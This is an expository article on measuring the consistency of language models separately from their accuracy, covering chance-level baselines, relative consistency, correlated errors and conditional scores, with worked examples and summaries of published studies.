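# Separating consistency from accuracy when measuring the coherence of AI models

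## What a consistency score measures and how accuracy enters it

A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) is consistent if it tends to give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. This is one kind of coherence, the broader property of answers or probabilities fitting together. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Researchers usually report consistency and accuracy separately, but a model that answers every question correctly, however it is worded, is also consistent. A high consistency score can therefore largely reflect high accuracy.

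### Variants and the scores built on them

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested models on incomplete sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...". These sentences are variants, meaning versions of one question whose correct answers constrain each other. Here the correct answer to both is the television network NBC. A model that completes one with NBC and the other with ABC is inconsistent, while a model that completes both with ABC is consistent but wrong. Elazar and colleagues accept this result because their definition of consistency doesn't mention truth and they measured correctness separately.

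Raw consistency is the share of pairs of variants of the same question that get the same answer, right or wrong. A question with n variants yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five variants give ten. All-correct consistency is the share of questions for which the model answers every variant correctly. In the study by Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, had an accuracy of 48.1%, a raw consistency of 61.1% and an all-correct consistency of 29.5%. They also scored a simple rule that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact, which was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

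Variants of a question can have different correct answers. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives the example of asking which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and then which has fewer. The correct answers are Marsilea and then Brabejum, so a model that answers Marsilea both times contradicts itself. For such pairs, "the same answer" has to mean a compatible answer. Researchers call these bundles of variants contrast sets, and *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced all-correct consistency under the name contrast consistency. This measure is a stricter form of accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase in a bundle scores zero on that bundle.

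### Why researchers measure consistency

Consistency can be measured from a model's answers alone, without the answer key that accuracy requires, which makes it attractive for questions that people cannot check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecasting model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Whether or not that forecast is good, to be consistent the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

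They applied the same idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling rights cannot change who is winning. Yet the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them. Even a beginner can see that the evaluations should match, although a human expert could not have graded them individually. Forecasts are also hard to grade when they are made, because the outcomes are not yet known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and Sudhir (2024) found that consistency scores, which are available immediately, correlate with the accuracy scores computed after the events.

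Coherence can be used to train models as well as test them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model on its own labels, because human supervision becomes unreliable on tasks that people cannot do well. An algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that obey simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to one problem cannot both be true. The model then trains on those labels. On a test of mathematical correctness and a test of common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. However, agreement alone cannot reveal an error that a model repeats every time.

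### The four outcomes for a pair of answers

Suppose the Seinfeld question comes with four options: NBC, ABC, CBS and Fox. A pair of answers to its two wordings can turn out in four ways. The table shows these outcomes with counts for two invented models, S and L, which serve as a worked example from here on. Each model answers 100 four-option questions, each in two wordings, for a total of 200 answers per model.

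| Outcome | Example | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | NBC, NBC | 30 | 84 |
| One right | NBC, ABC | 20 | 12 |
| Both wrong, same answer | ABC, ABC | 20 | 1 |
| Both wrong, different answers | ABC, CBS | 30 | 3 |

Joint correctness is the term for whether both answers in a pair are right, one is right or both are wrong. The table splits the last case in two, because two wrong answers may or may not agree. Write p, q, r and t for the shares of pairs in the four rows, from top to bottom. Then:

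- accuracy = p + q/2
- raw consistency = p + r
- all-correct consistency = p

Model S has 2 × 30 + 20 = 80 correct answers out of 200, an accuracy of 40%. Its raw consistency is 30 + 20 = 50%. Model L has 2 × 84 + 12 = 180 correct answers, an accuracy of 90%, and its raw consistency is 84 + 1 = 85%.

The share of pairs with two right answers, p, counts toward both accuracy and raw consistency, and when accuracy is high, most pairs are of this kind. A pair of paraphrases can disagree only if at least one of its answers is wrong. Model L gave 20 wrong answers, so at most 20 of its 100 pairs can disagree, and its raw consistency could not have fallen below 80% however erratic its errors were. In general, a model with accuracy a has a raw consistency of at least 2a − 1. At 99% accuracy the minimum is 98%, and at 100% accuracy the model has to be perfectly consistent. At 50% accuracy or less the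 minimum is zero, so Model S could have had any raw consistency from 0 to 100%.

Raw consistency alone does not show whether L is more consistent than S or only more accurate. L's raw consistency is 35 points higher, but 84 of its 85 matching pairs match because both answers are right, whereas 20 of S's 50 matching pairs are repeated mistakes. L also scores only 5 points above the lowest consistency its accuracy allows. That floor assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors, so it differs from the chance level, which is the consistency expected from accuracy alone if errors were independent.

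### High consistency with low accuracy

Consistency and accuracy can differ widely in less accurate models. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five small models that can run on an ordinary clinic computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical question sets, in five prompt styles: the original text, a formal version, a plain version, one that told the model to play a physician, and the bare question. Hariprasad turned off the randomness in the models' output, so any change in an answer came from the prompt.

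Google's Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on all three sets (0.845 to 0.888) and the lowest accuracy (33.0 to 43.5%) among the four models trained to follow instructions. The fifth model, Meditron-7B, lacked that training and was even less accurate, often because it gave no usable answer. Meta's Llama 3.2 was the most accurate.

| Question set | Gemma 2 consistency | Gemma 2 accuracy | Llama 3.2 consistency | Llama 3.2 accuracy |
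|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.888 | 40.0% | 0.776 | 49.0% |
| MedMCQA | 0.851 | 43.5% | 0.774 | 55.5% |
| PubMedQA | 0.845 | 33.0% | 0.807 | 65.0% |

One MedQA question describes a 38-year-old woman with chest pain that wakes her at night. The correct treatment is isosorbide dinitrate, but Gemma 2 chose propranolol under all five prompts. It was fully consistent on 127 of the 200 MedQA questions (63.5%). It gave the same wrong answer all five times on 77 of those, which leaves about 50 that it got right every time.

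The consistency figures here are majority scores. For each question, Hariprasad computed the share of the five answers that matched the most common one. Raw consistency is instead the share of answer pairs that agree. On a question about blood oxygen during exercise, for example, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini chose A under two prompts and B under the other three. Its majority score is 3/5, or 0.60, but its raw consistency is 0.40 because only four of the ten possible pairs agree. If all five answers to a four-option question are valid, at least two must match, so the majority score cannot fall below 0.40.

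The contrast between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 is weaker than it looks in the table. On MedQA, the difference in consistency was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy narrowly was not (p = 0.051). On PubMedQA, the difference in accuracy was significant and the difference in consistency was not. Both were significant only on MedMCQA, and that is without correcting for the number of tests. The existence of steady error does not depend on these comparisons, and earlier work also shows it. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2021) describes a small model that labelled every pair of sentences in one test "equivalent", which made it 100% consistent and 68.4% accurate. Training can produce the same behaviour. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only to match its answers across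 paraphrases ended up giving one answer, such as "Yes", to everything, so the researchers had to add a reward for correct answers.

People can also be more consistent than accurate. Jang and colleagues asked five annotators to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then presented the two sentences in reverse order, with labels that kept the meaning fixed. The annotators were 77.3% accurate and 96.0% consistent, while RoBERTa-large, a model of the time, was 90.0% accurate and 64.3% consistent. The human sample was small, at 30 items per annotator. In a separate test by Wen and colleagues, human labels for the gender of a blog post's author were perfectly consistent and 60% accurate.

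Hariprasad concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent. For models with accuracies between 33 and 65% that is a reasonable description, since the arithmetic hardly constrains them, but it does not carry over to strong models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put questions from financial examinations and financial reports to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with ten kinds of change to each question. They sorted 23,170 observations by whether the answer was correct and whether consistency reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1:

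| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 84.5% | 5.2% |
| Low consistency | 6.8% | 3.5% |

Consistency helped predict correctness. About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the others. But highly consistent answers were so common that they still made up 60% of all the wrong answers. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant.

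Accuracy can also stay steady while a model's answers vary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models several paraphrases of each question and took the most common answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 80.6% to 82.1%. Yet the answer to the original wording differed from the most common answer on 12.7% of the questions. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so average accuracy changed little.

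### A property in its own right, with no standard measure

Several groups hold that consistency is worth measuring for its own sake. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, call it "a desideratum of independent value from accuracy", because other software may rely on a model giving the same answer in every language. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, accept that consistency might predict accuracy but regard consistency as "fundamentally an independent property" of a model and a prompt. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, want researchers to report the two separately and study how they depend on each other. The position in *CAT* fits the arithmetic best, because a consistency score can still depend statistically on accuracy even though consistency is a separate concept, defined without reference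 to truth.

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found "no standard approaches to assessing model consistency" and no common definition of it. Some of the definitions in use contradict each other. Some researchers reword a question and compare the answers. Others ask a model the same question repeatedly and compare its answers, which can exaggerate inconsistency if the randomness setting is high. Researchers also use different names for the same measure. Faghih and colleagues call all-correct consistency "reliable capability", and Cavalin and colleagues call it "MCA(1.0)".

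With free-text answers, even deciding whether two answers are the same is difficult. Wu and colleagues asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of model responses were in meaning, and found that the usual automated measures typically matched those ratings poorly. Multiple-choice questions avoid that difficulty but leave open which of the four outcomes should count as consistent. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, count a pair as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong. They defined this score for questions with two options, where two wrong answers to paraphrases are always the same answer, so it equals raw consistency there. With four options the scores diverge, as models S and L show:

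| What counts as consistent | Model S | Model L | Lead of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer (raw consistency) | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Both right (all-correct consistency) | 30% | 84% | 54 points |
| Both right or both wrong | 80% | 88% | 8 points |

The lead nearly vanishes in the last row because that rule credits model S with the 30 pairs in which it gave two different wrong answers.

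## Calculating the consistency that accuracy alone would produce

Comparing each model's raw consistency with its chance level shows how much of the 35-point gap between models S and L comes from accuracy. Accuracy also sets a minimum and a maximum for consistency, and the chance level lies between them.

### The lowest and highest possible scores

The minimum raw consistency is still 2a − 1 when a model is more accurate on one wording than on the other, if a is the average of the two accuracies. If the accuracies are a1 and a2, the share of pairs that disagree is at most (1 − a1) + (1 − a2), so the minimum is a1 + a2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the same bound for two separately trained models, whose rate of disagreement researchers call churn.

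Raw consistency has a stricter minimum on yes-or-no questions. Two wrong answers always match on these questions, so a model contradicts itself only when it gets exactly one of the two wordings right. A model that is right 20% of the time on each wording can contradict itself on at most 40% of pairs, so its raw consistency is at least 60%.

The maximum raw consistency is 1 − |a1 − a2|, where a1 and a2 are the model's accuracies on the two wordings. If the accuracies are equal, the maximum is 100%, however low they are. If a model is right on 91% of questions in one wording and 90% in the other, at least 1% of the pairs must combine a right answer with a wrong one, so raw consistency cannot exceed 99%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that two versions of a classifier with these accuracies could disagree on as little as 1% of cases or as much as 19%.

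### The chance level

Suppose a model has accuracy a on both wordings of a question with k options, and that getting one wording right makes it no more likely to get the other right. Both answers are then right with probability a². Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². If wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, the second wrong answer matches the first one time in k − 1. Adding the two ways of matching gives:

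chance level = a² + (1 − a)²/(k − 1)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use this formula for agreement between two different models. They replace a² with a1 × a2 and (1 − a)² with (1 − a1)(1 − a2), which also works for two wordings of unequal difficulty. Instead of accuracy, they use the average probability that a model assigns to the correct option. If questions have different numbers of options, they average 1/(k − 1) over the questions.

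| Accuracy | Lowest possible, 4 options | Chance level, 2 options | Chance level, 4 options | Chance level, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| 40% | 0% | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 52% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 81% |

With four options, a model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy gains 48 percentage points of raw consistency even if its errors remain completely random. The number of options strongly affects chance agreement at low accuracy but has little effect at 90%, where nearly all chance agreement comes from pairs of right answers.

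Assume that S is 40% accurate on each wording and L is 90% accurate on each. The chance level for S is 0.16 + 0.36/3 = 28%, and its raw consistency is 50%. For L it is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 81.3%, and its raw consistency is 85%. S is 22 points above chance and L only 3.7. The same assumptions also give an expected count for each of the four outcomes:

| Outcome | S, observed | S, expected | L, observed | L, expected |
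|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 16 | 84 | 81 |
| One right | 20 | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 20 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 30 | 24 | 3 | 0.7 |

Accuracy accounts for more than all of L's lead in raw consistency, since the two chance levels differ by 53 points and the observed scores by only 35. The models' excesses over chance are not directly comparable, because L could exceed its chance level by at most 18.7 points and S by at most 72. The coefficient kappa adjusts for this difference.

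Some researchers use a chance level that depends only on the test format. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures whether models agree with their own earlier answers when asked to evaluate them, sets chance at 1/2 for every yes-or-no judgement. For four-option questions, the same approach would set chance at 25% for every model. L would then appear to be 60 points above chance, and its high accuracy would again count as consistency.

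### Popular wrong options and favourite letters

The formula assumes that errors on the two wordings are independent and that wrong answers spread evenly. The second assumption is easy to relax. If a model's wrong answers fall on the three wrong options in shares w1, w2 and w3, two independent wrong answers match with probability w1² + w2² + w3². An even spread gives 1/3, while shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. With those shares on every question, the chance level for S rises from 28% to 35.4%, but the level for L rises only from 81.3% to 81.5%. If all the errors on each question fall on the same wrong option, the levels are 52% for S and 82% for L, so an observed score of 50% at S's accuracy would be below chance.

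When models answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong option much more often than they would if their errors were spread evenly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% that an even spread predicts. For 349 models on a second set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against a predicted 12.7%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

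In *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 17 models answered questions modelled on professional finance exams. On 369 hard questions, the most popular wrong option received a median of 92% of the wrong answers. An even spread would have given it about 60%, since most of these questions had only two wrong options. Lin and colleagues caution that shared flaws in the models need not be the cause, because examiners write wrong options around plausible mistakes.

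These studies compare different models, not one model's answers to two wordings of a question. But if many models choose the same wrong option, a single model will presumably tend to choose it under both wordings, so 1/(k − 1) is probably too low for repeated answers as well.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) replaces the assumption of an even spread with a measured rate. The study tested 38 models, and for each pair it used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose the other models gave ten wrong answers to a question, seven on one option, two on another and one on a third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of these answers, 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 44 match, a rate of 49%. The measured rate was up to 3.2 times the 1/(k − 1) expected from an even spread.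 For one model and two wordings, the measured rate h can replace 1/(k − 1) in the formula, giving a² + (1 − a)²h.

Whether to make this substitution depends on the purpose of the score. A model that picks the same tempting wrong option under both wordings has a stable answer, and a user who only wants to know whether its answers will change may not care why. The measured rate is better for finding out whether the model repeats its errors more often than the questions themselves would lead any model to.

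A preference for one letter also raises the consistency expected by chance. Suppose a model picks letters at random, regardless of the question, choosing A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each. If the correct answers are evenly distributed over the four letters, its accuracy is 25% and the formula predicts a consistency of 25%. But two independent answers match with probability 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 52%. A model that always answers A is 100% consistent at the same accuracy. Researchers can remove this effect by shuffling the options separately for each wording and comparing the content of the chosen options instead of their letters. The first model's answers would then match 25% of the time.

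Position bias varies with the model and the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured how much accuracy changed. With a plain request for an answer, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B differed by 15.3 points between its best and worst positions. The difference was 56.9 points when the prompt included five example questions, and 5.1 points when it instead asked the model to think step by step. For GPT-5.2, the three differences were 3.6, 2.2 and 3.6 points, but the difference was 20.8 points on questions in Chinese.

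Letter preferences probably matter less than tempting options. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it chose D only about 15% of the time on 48 science questions, even after the options were reordered. Ding therefore calculated a chance level for matching errors that preserved each model's distribution of wrong letters, instead of assuming 1/3. For GPT-4.1 paired with each of three Claude models, the chance levels were 31%, 38% and 27%, fairly close to 1/3, while the observed rates were 67%, 71% and 50%. Letter preferences explain little of the agreement in any of the three pairs, although each comparison uses only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong.

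### Relative consistency

A chance level gives the expected score, but not how far above it a model must score before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. To measure this, Johnson and Marasović use relative consistency, the probability that an equally accurate model with randomly placed errors would be no more consistent than the one tested. They apply it to all-correct consistency.

Take n bundles of two variants, so that the model gives 2n answers. Johnson and Marasović write a for the number of correct answers, not their share, and c for the number of bundles with two correct answers. The possible values of c run from a minimum to a maximum:

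- minimum c = a − n if a is greater than n, and 0 otherwise
- maximum c = a/2, rounded down

The model has 2n − a wrong answers, and each can spoil at most one bundle, so at least n − (2n − a) = a − n bundles are entirely correct. The number of entirely correct bundles, c, is largest when the correct answers fall in the same bundles. For S, with 80 correct answers in 100 bundles, c can be anything from 0 to 40. For L, with 180 correct answers, c must be between 80 and 90.

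The next step is to count arrangements. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. The number of ways to place a correct answers among 2n positions is:

M(a) = C(2n, a)

The number of those arrangements with exactly c fully correct bundles is:

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

The first factor counts the ways to choose the c bundles that are fully correct. These bundles contain 2c correct answers. The remaining a − 2c correct answers must each be in a different bundle, since two in the same bundle would make it fully correct too. The second factor counts the ways to choose those bundles from the n − c that are left. The third counts the ways to choose which of the two answers in each of those bundles is correct.

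If every arrangement is equally likely, the probability of c fully correct bundles is m(c, a)/M(a). Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities from the minimum through the model's own c. The paper's abstract instead describes the score as the chance that an equally accurate model would do better, but the formula and all the reported results use the sum.

With five bundles of two answers each and eight correct answers in total, there are C(10, 8) = 45 ways to arrange the correct answers. The number of fully correct bundles is at least 8 − 5 = 3 and at most 8/2 = 4.

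| Fully correct bundles | Calculation of m(c, 8) | Arrangements | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C(5, 3) × C(2, 2) × 2² | 40 of 45 | 88.9% |
| 4 | C(5, 4) × C(1, 0) × 2⁰ | 5 of 45 | 100% |

A model with three fully correct bundles has the worst possible result for its accuracy but still scores 88.9%, because the sum includes ties. This matters mainly in small test sets, where a single value of c can account for most of the arrangements.

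Relative consistency can fall while accuracy and all-correct consistency both rise. Johnson and Marasović simulate two models on 100 bundles. The first has 65% accuracy and 45% all-correct consistency, for a relative consistency of 93.0%. The second has 75% accuracy and 55% all-correct consistency, but its relative consistency is 37.1%. Squaring the accuracy gives the all-correct consistency expected by chance. The first model's 45% is slightly above its chance level of 42%, while the second model's 55% is slightly below its chance level of 56%.

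Johnson and Marasović conclude that the second model is better to use, while the first model's training did more to encourage consistent answers. The claim about training has weaker support, because the first model's result could easily be luck. By the counting formulas, about 15% of random arrangements with 130 correct answers out of 200 have at least 45 fully correct bundles.

They also rescored published results, including four from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. The table adds the consistency expected by chance, which is again the square of the accuracy.

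| Test | Bundles | Accuracy | Expected by chance | All-correct consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD parsing (sentence structure) | 150 | 55.3% | 30.6% | 17.3% | about 0% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 974 | 40.1% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 646 | 26.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 95.2% |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 217 | 88.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 97.6% |

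The parsing and ROPES models have almost the same all-correct consistency, but the parser's is far below chance and the ROPES model's is a little above it. The parser's task was to identify which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" describes the demanding. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* reports that the parser almost never changed its choice when the phrase changed. It therefore tended to get exactly one sentence of each pair right, which pushes all-correct consistency below chance.

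A fixed habit has the opposite effect on paraphrases, where the same answer is right both times or wrong both times. Johnson and Marasović's scores for UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, show both effects. The questions were about passages containing a negation, and each pair matched an original passage with an edited one. When the edit only paraphrased the negation, accuracy was 66.3%, all-correct consistency 58.2% and relative consistency 100%. The other two kinds of edit can change the right answer. When the edit changed what was negated, accuracy was almost the same, at 66.8%, but all-correct consistency was 42.9% and relative consistency 17.1%. When the edit removed the negation, the three scores were 67.1%, 42.4% and 10.1%. A relative consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the variants share an answer.

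### Limits of relative consistency

The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false in practice. Suppose that S always answers 25 of its 100 questions correctly and has an independent 20% chance of being right on each wording of the other 75. Its accuracy is still 25% + 15% = 40%, as before. It should get both wordings right on 25 + 75 × 0.04 = 28 questions, close to the 30 it actually got and far above the 16 that the equal-difficulty calculation predicts. A model can therefore score high just because some questions are easier for it than others, which also affects comparisons between models.

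The counting also treats the two variants in a bundle as equally hard, which lowers the score when they are not. On MC-TACO, the model was right on 38.0% of the original questions but only 14.0% of the edited ones. If its errors were independent, it would get both right in 0.38 × 0.14 = 5.3% of bundles, not the 6.8% calculated from its average accuracy. At most 14% of bundles can be fully correct, whereas the formula allows up to 26%. The model got both right in 8.0% of bundles, so it is more consistent than its relative consistency of 95.2% suggests. These figures are approximate because Johnson and Marasović had to assume that accuracy on the full original test matched accuracy on the questions chosen for editing.

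A larger difficulty is that relative consistency, like a p-value, depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work, and one minus the relative consistency score is the probability that random errors would produce strictly more fully correct bundles. The ROPES model was only 1.5 points above chance but scored 97.8% because the test had 974 bundles. With 100 bundles and 40% accuracy, a similar margin over chance would mean 17 or 18 fully correct bundles and a score of 75% or 86%.

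With enough bundles, any model slightly more consistent than chance approaches 100%, and the score no longer distinguishes between models. S and L both score above 99% with only 100 bundles each, and L's relative consistency is 99.95%. Random errors would produce 30 or more fully correct bundles about three times in a billion at S's accuracy, and 84 or more about 0.7% of the time at L's. L has only three more fully correct bundles than expected, compared with 14 for S, but it scores so highly because its high accuracy leaves little room for random variation. The standard deviation of c is about 0.9 bundles for L and 2.4 for S.

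Saturation also affects one of the reanalyses. Dua and colleagues had compared three ways of training a model on 844 bundles from ROPES, and Johnson and Marasović found a relative consistency of 100.0% for all three.

| Training | Accuracy | Expected by chance | All-correct consistency | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.7% | 43.2% | 52.1% | 8.9 points |
| With a penalty for wrong answers | 68.3% | 46.6% | 55.6% | 9.0 points |
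| With contrasts between variants | 76.6% | 58.7% | 64.7% | 6.0 points |

The excess over chance was smaller for the third method than for the other two, but the scores don't show this because they were already at their maximum. The equal scores therefore don't establish Johnson and Marasović's conclusion that the last two methods improved accuracy and consistency without any loss of relative consistency. A score of 100% means that random errors would almost never do better, but a better result may still be possible. The model with standard training could have had up to 65.7% of its bundles fully correct, and S could have had 40 instead of 30. Johnson and Marasović are wrong to write that models with this score "have reached a consistency peak for their accuracy".

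Relative consistency is very sensitive to small changes when it is in the middle of its range. In the test that altered what was negated, a different training method left UnifiedQA-v2's all-correct consistency at 42.86% and lowered its accuracy only from 66.84% to 66.33%, but its relative consistency rose from 17.1% to 30.4%.

Larger bundles need more complicated formulas, which Johnson and Marasović provide but generally advise against using. With b variants per bundle, the chance that a model gets all of them right is its accuracy raised to the power b. At 90% accuracy, this is 81% for two variants and 59% for five. Johnson and Marasović warn that a high score on one pair within a larger bundle tends to produce a high score for the whole bundle, even if the model handles the other variants poorly.

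Johnson and Marasović consider two simpler scores and reject them because neither is a probability. The first rescales c so that 0% is the lowest value possible at the model's accuracy and 100% is the highest. S scores 30/40 = 75% and L scores (84 − 80)/(90 − 80) = 40%. The second divides the number of fully correct bundles by the number with at least one right answer, which gives 30/50 = 60% for S and 84/96 = 87.5% for L. The two scores rank the models in opposite orders, and on both, the score that random errors would produce varies with the model's accuracy. On the rescaled score, for example, random errors would give S about 40% and L about 10%.

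A ratio avoids saturation and still uses randomly placed errors as the baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, simulated 100 responders for each model, each with the model's exact accuracy and randomly placed errors. It then divided the observed disagreement by the average disagreement in the simulations. Applying the same calculation to raw consistency, with the chance formula instead of simulations, gives 50/72 = 0.69 for S and 15/18.7 = 0.80 for L. S therefore contradicts itself 31% less often than it would if its errors were randomly placed, and L 20% less often. More bundles would make these ratios more precise without pushing them toward an extreme.

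## Scoring right answers and wrong answers separately

Raw consistency and its chance level both combine repeated right answers with repeated mistakes. Conditional consistency separates them by measuring consistency only over cases with a given correctness, such as pairs in which both answers are wrong.

### Two conditional scores for models S and L

Consistency given a right first answer is the probability that a model answers the second wording correctly if it answered the first correctly. Agreement when both are wrong is the share of matching answers among pairs with two wrong answers. In terms of the shares p (both right), q (one right), r (both wrong, same answer) and t (both wrong, different answers), and if the model is equally accurate on both wordings:

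- consistency given a right first answer = p/(p + q/2)
- agreement when both are wrong = r/(r + t)

Model S answers the first wording correctly on 40 questions and also answers the second wording correctly on 30 of those. For Model L, the figures are 90 and 84. Model S gets both wordings wrong on 50 questions and gives the same wrong answer to both on 20 of them. Model L gets both wordings wrong on 4 questions and gives the same wrong answer to both on 1 of them.

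| Score | S | Chance level for S | L | Chance level for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency given a right first answer | 75% | 40% | 93% | 90% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

L is more consistent than S when it is right but less consistent when it is wrong, so the claim that the better model is more consistent is true only for the score on right answers.

If errors were independent, a right first answer would not make a right second answer any more likely, so the chance level for the first row is the model's accuracy. L's 93% is barely above its accuracy. For the second row, the chance level is 1/(k − 1) for k options, whatever the model's accuracy, if wrong answers are spread evenly. Agreement when both answers are wrong is therefore easier to compare between models, but accurate models produce so few pairs of errors that one more match would raise L's score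 from 25% to 50%.

Some researchers measure how often a model repeats a wrong first answer, counting all the questions it first got wrong, even those it gets right the second time. S repeats 20 of its 60 wrong first answers (33%) and L repeats one of its 10 (10%). This score depends strongly on accuracy, because a wrong answer can also change into a right one. The rate expected by chance is (1 − a)/(k − 1), where a is accuracy, which gives 20% for S and 3% for L. A low score may therefore mean only that the model usually gets the second wording right.

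Some researchers still measure consistency only on questions that a model first answered correctly. In 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models this way, measuring how often paraphrasing a question changed a model's originally correct answer. They concluded that a correct answer to a single prompt is often a poor sign of reliability.

### Known and unknown facts

Elazar and colleagues introduced an early version of the split in 2021 with ParaRel, their collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. They counted a fact as known if a model completed at least one of its patterns correctly, and as unknown otherwise. For BERT-large, 65.7% of the facts counted as known. Its raw consistency was 65.2% on known facts and 48.1% on unknown ones. All seven models they tested were more consistent on known facts, by 12 to 17 percentage points.

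The definition puts known facts at a disadvantage. If a model completes four of a fact's eight patterns correctly, each of the four right answers disagrees with each of the four wrong ones, so at least 16 of the 28 pairs disagree. An unknown fact has no such guaranteed disagreements. The models were still more consistent on known facts.

With only two wordings, consistency on unknown facts equals agreement when both answers are wrong, and consistency on known facts is the second of the simpler scores that Johnson and Marasović rejected. That score was 60% for S and 87.5% for L, whereas independent errors would produce 25% and 82%.

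### One model in several languages

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested whether GPT-3.5 gave the same answers to a task after paraphrasing it in English or translating it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish. The model wrote these versions itself so that differences between its answers would reflect its own understanding and not someone else's translation. The tasks were simple factual questions, such as where a company has its headquarters, and four standard tests of language understanding.

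Ohmer and colleagues compared each consistency score with the consistency of two runs on identical English text, which was 87% or higher on every task, and with the upper bound set by any difference in accuracy between the two versions. The bound matters for spelled-out addition, where GPT-3.5 was right 99.4% of the time in English and 45.2% in German, and its consistency was 45.0%. When one version is almost always right, consistency is almost the same as the other version's accuracy, so they left this task out of their consistency results.

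On the other tasks, consistency usually fell well short of the bound. When asked who had won particular Olympic medals in downhill skiing, GPT-3.5 was 37.6% accurate on the original questions and 31.6% accurate on its own paraphrases of them. With those accuracies, its answers to the two versions could have matched on up to 94% of the questions, but they matched on 61.5%. Answers from two runs of the original questions matched on 88.9%. For example, the model correctly named the bronze medallist in the 1988 women's race but named a different skier for the paraphrase.

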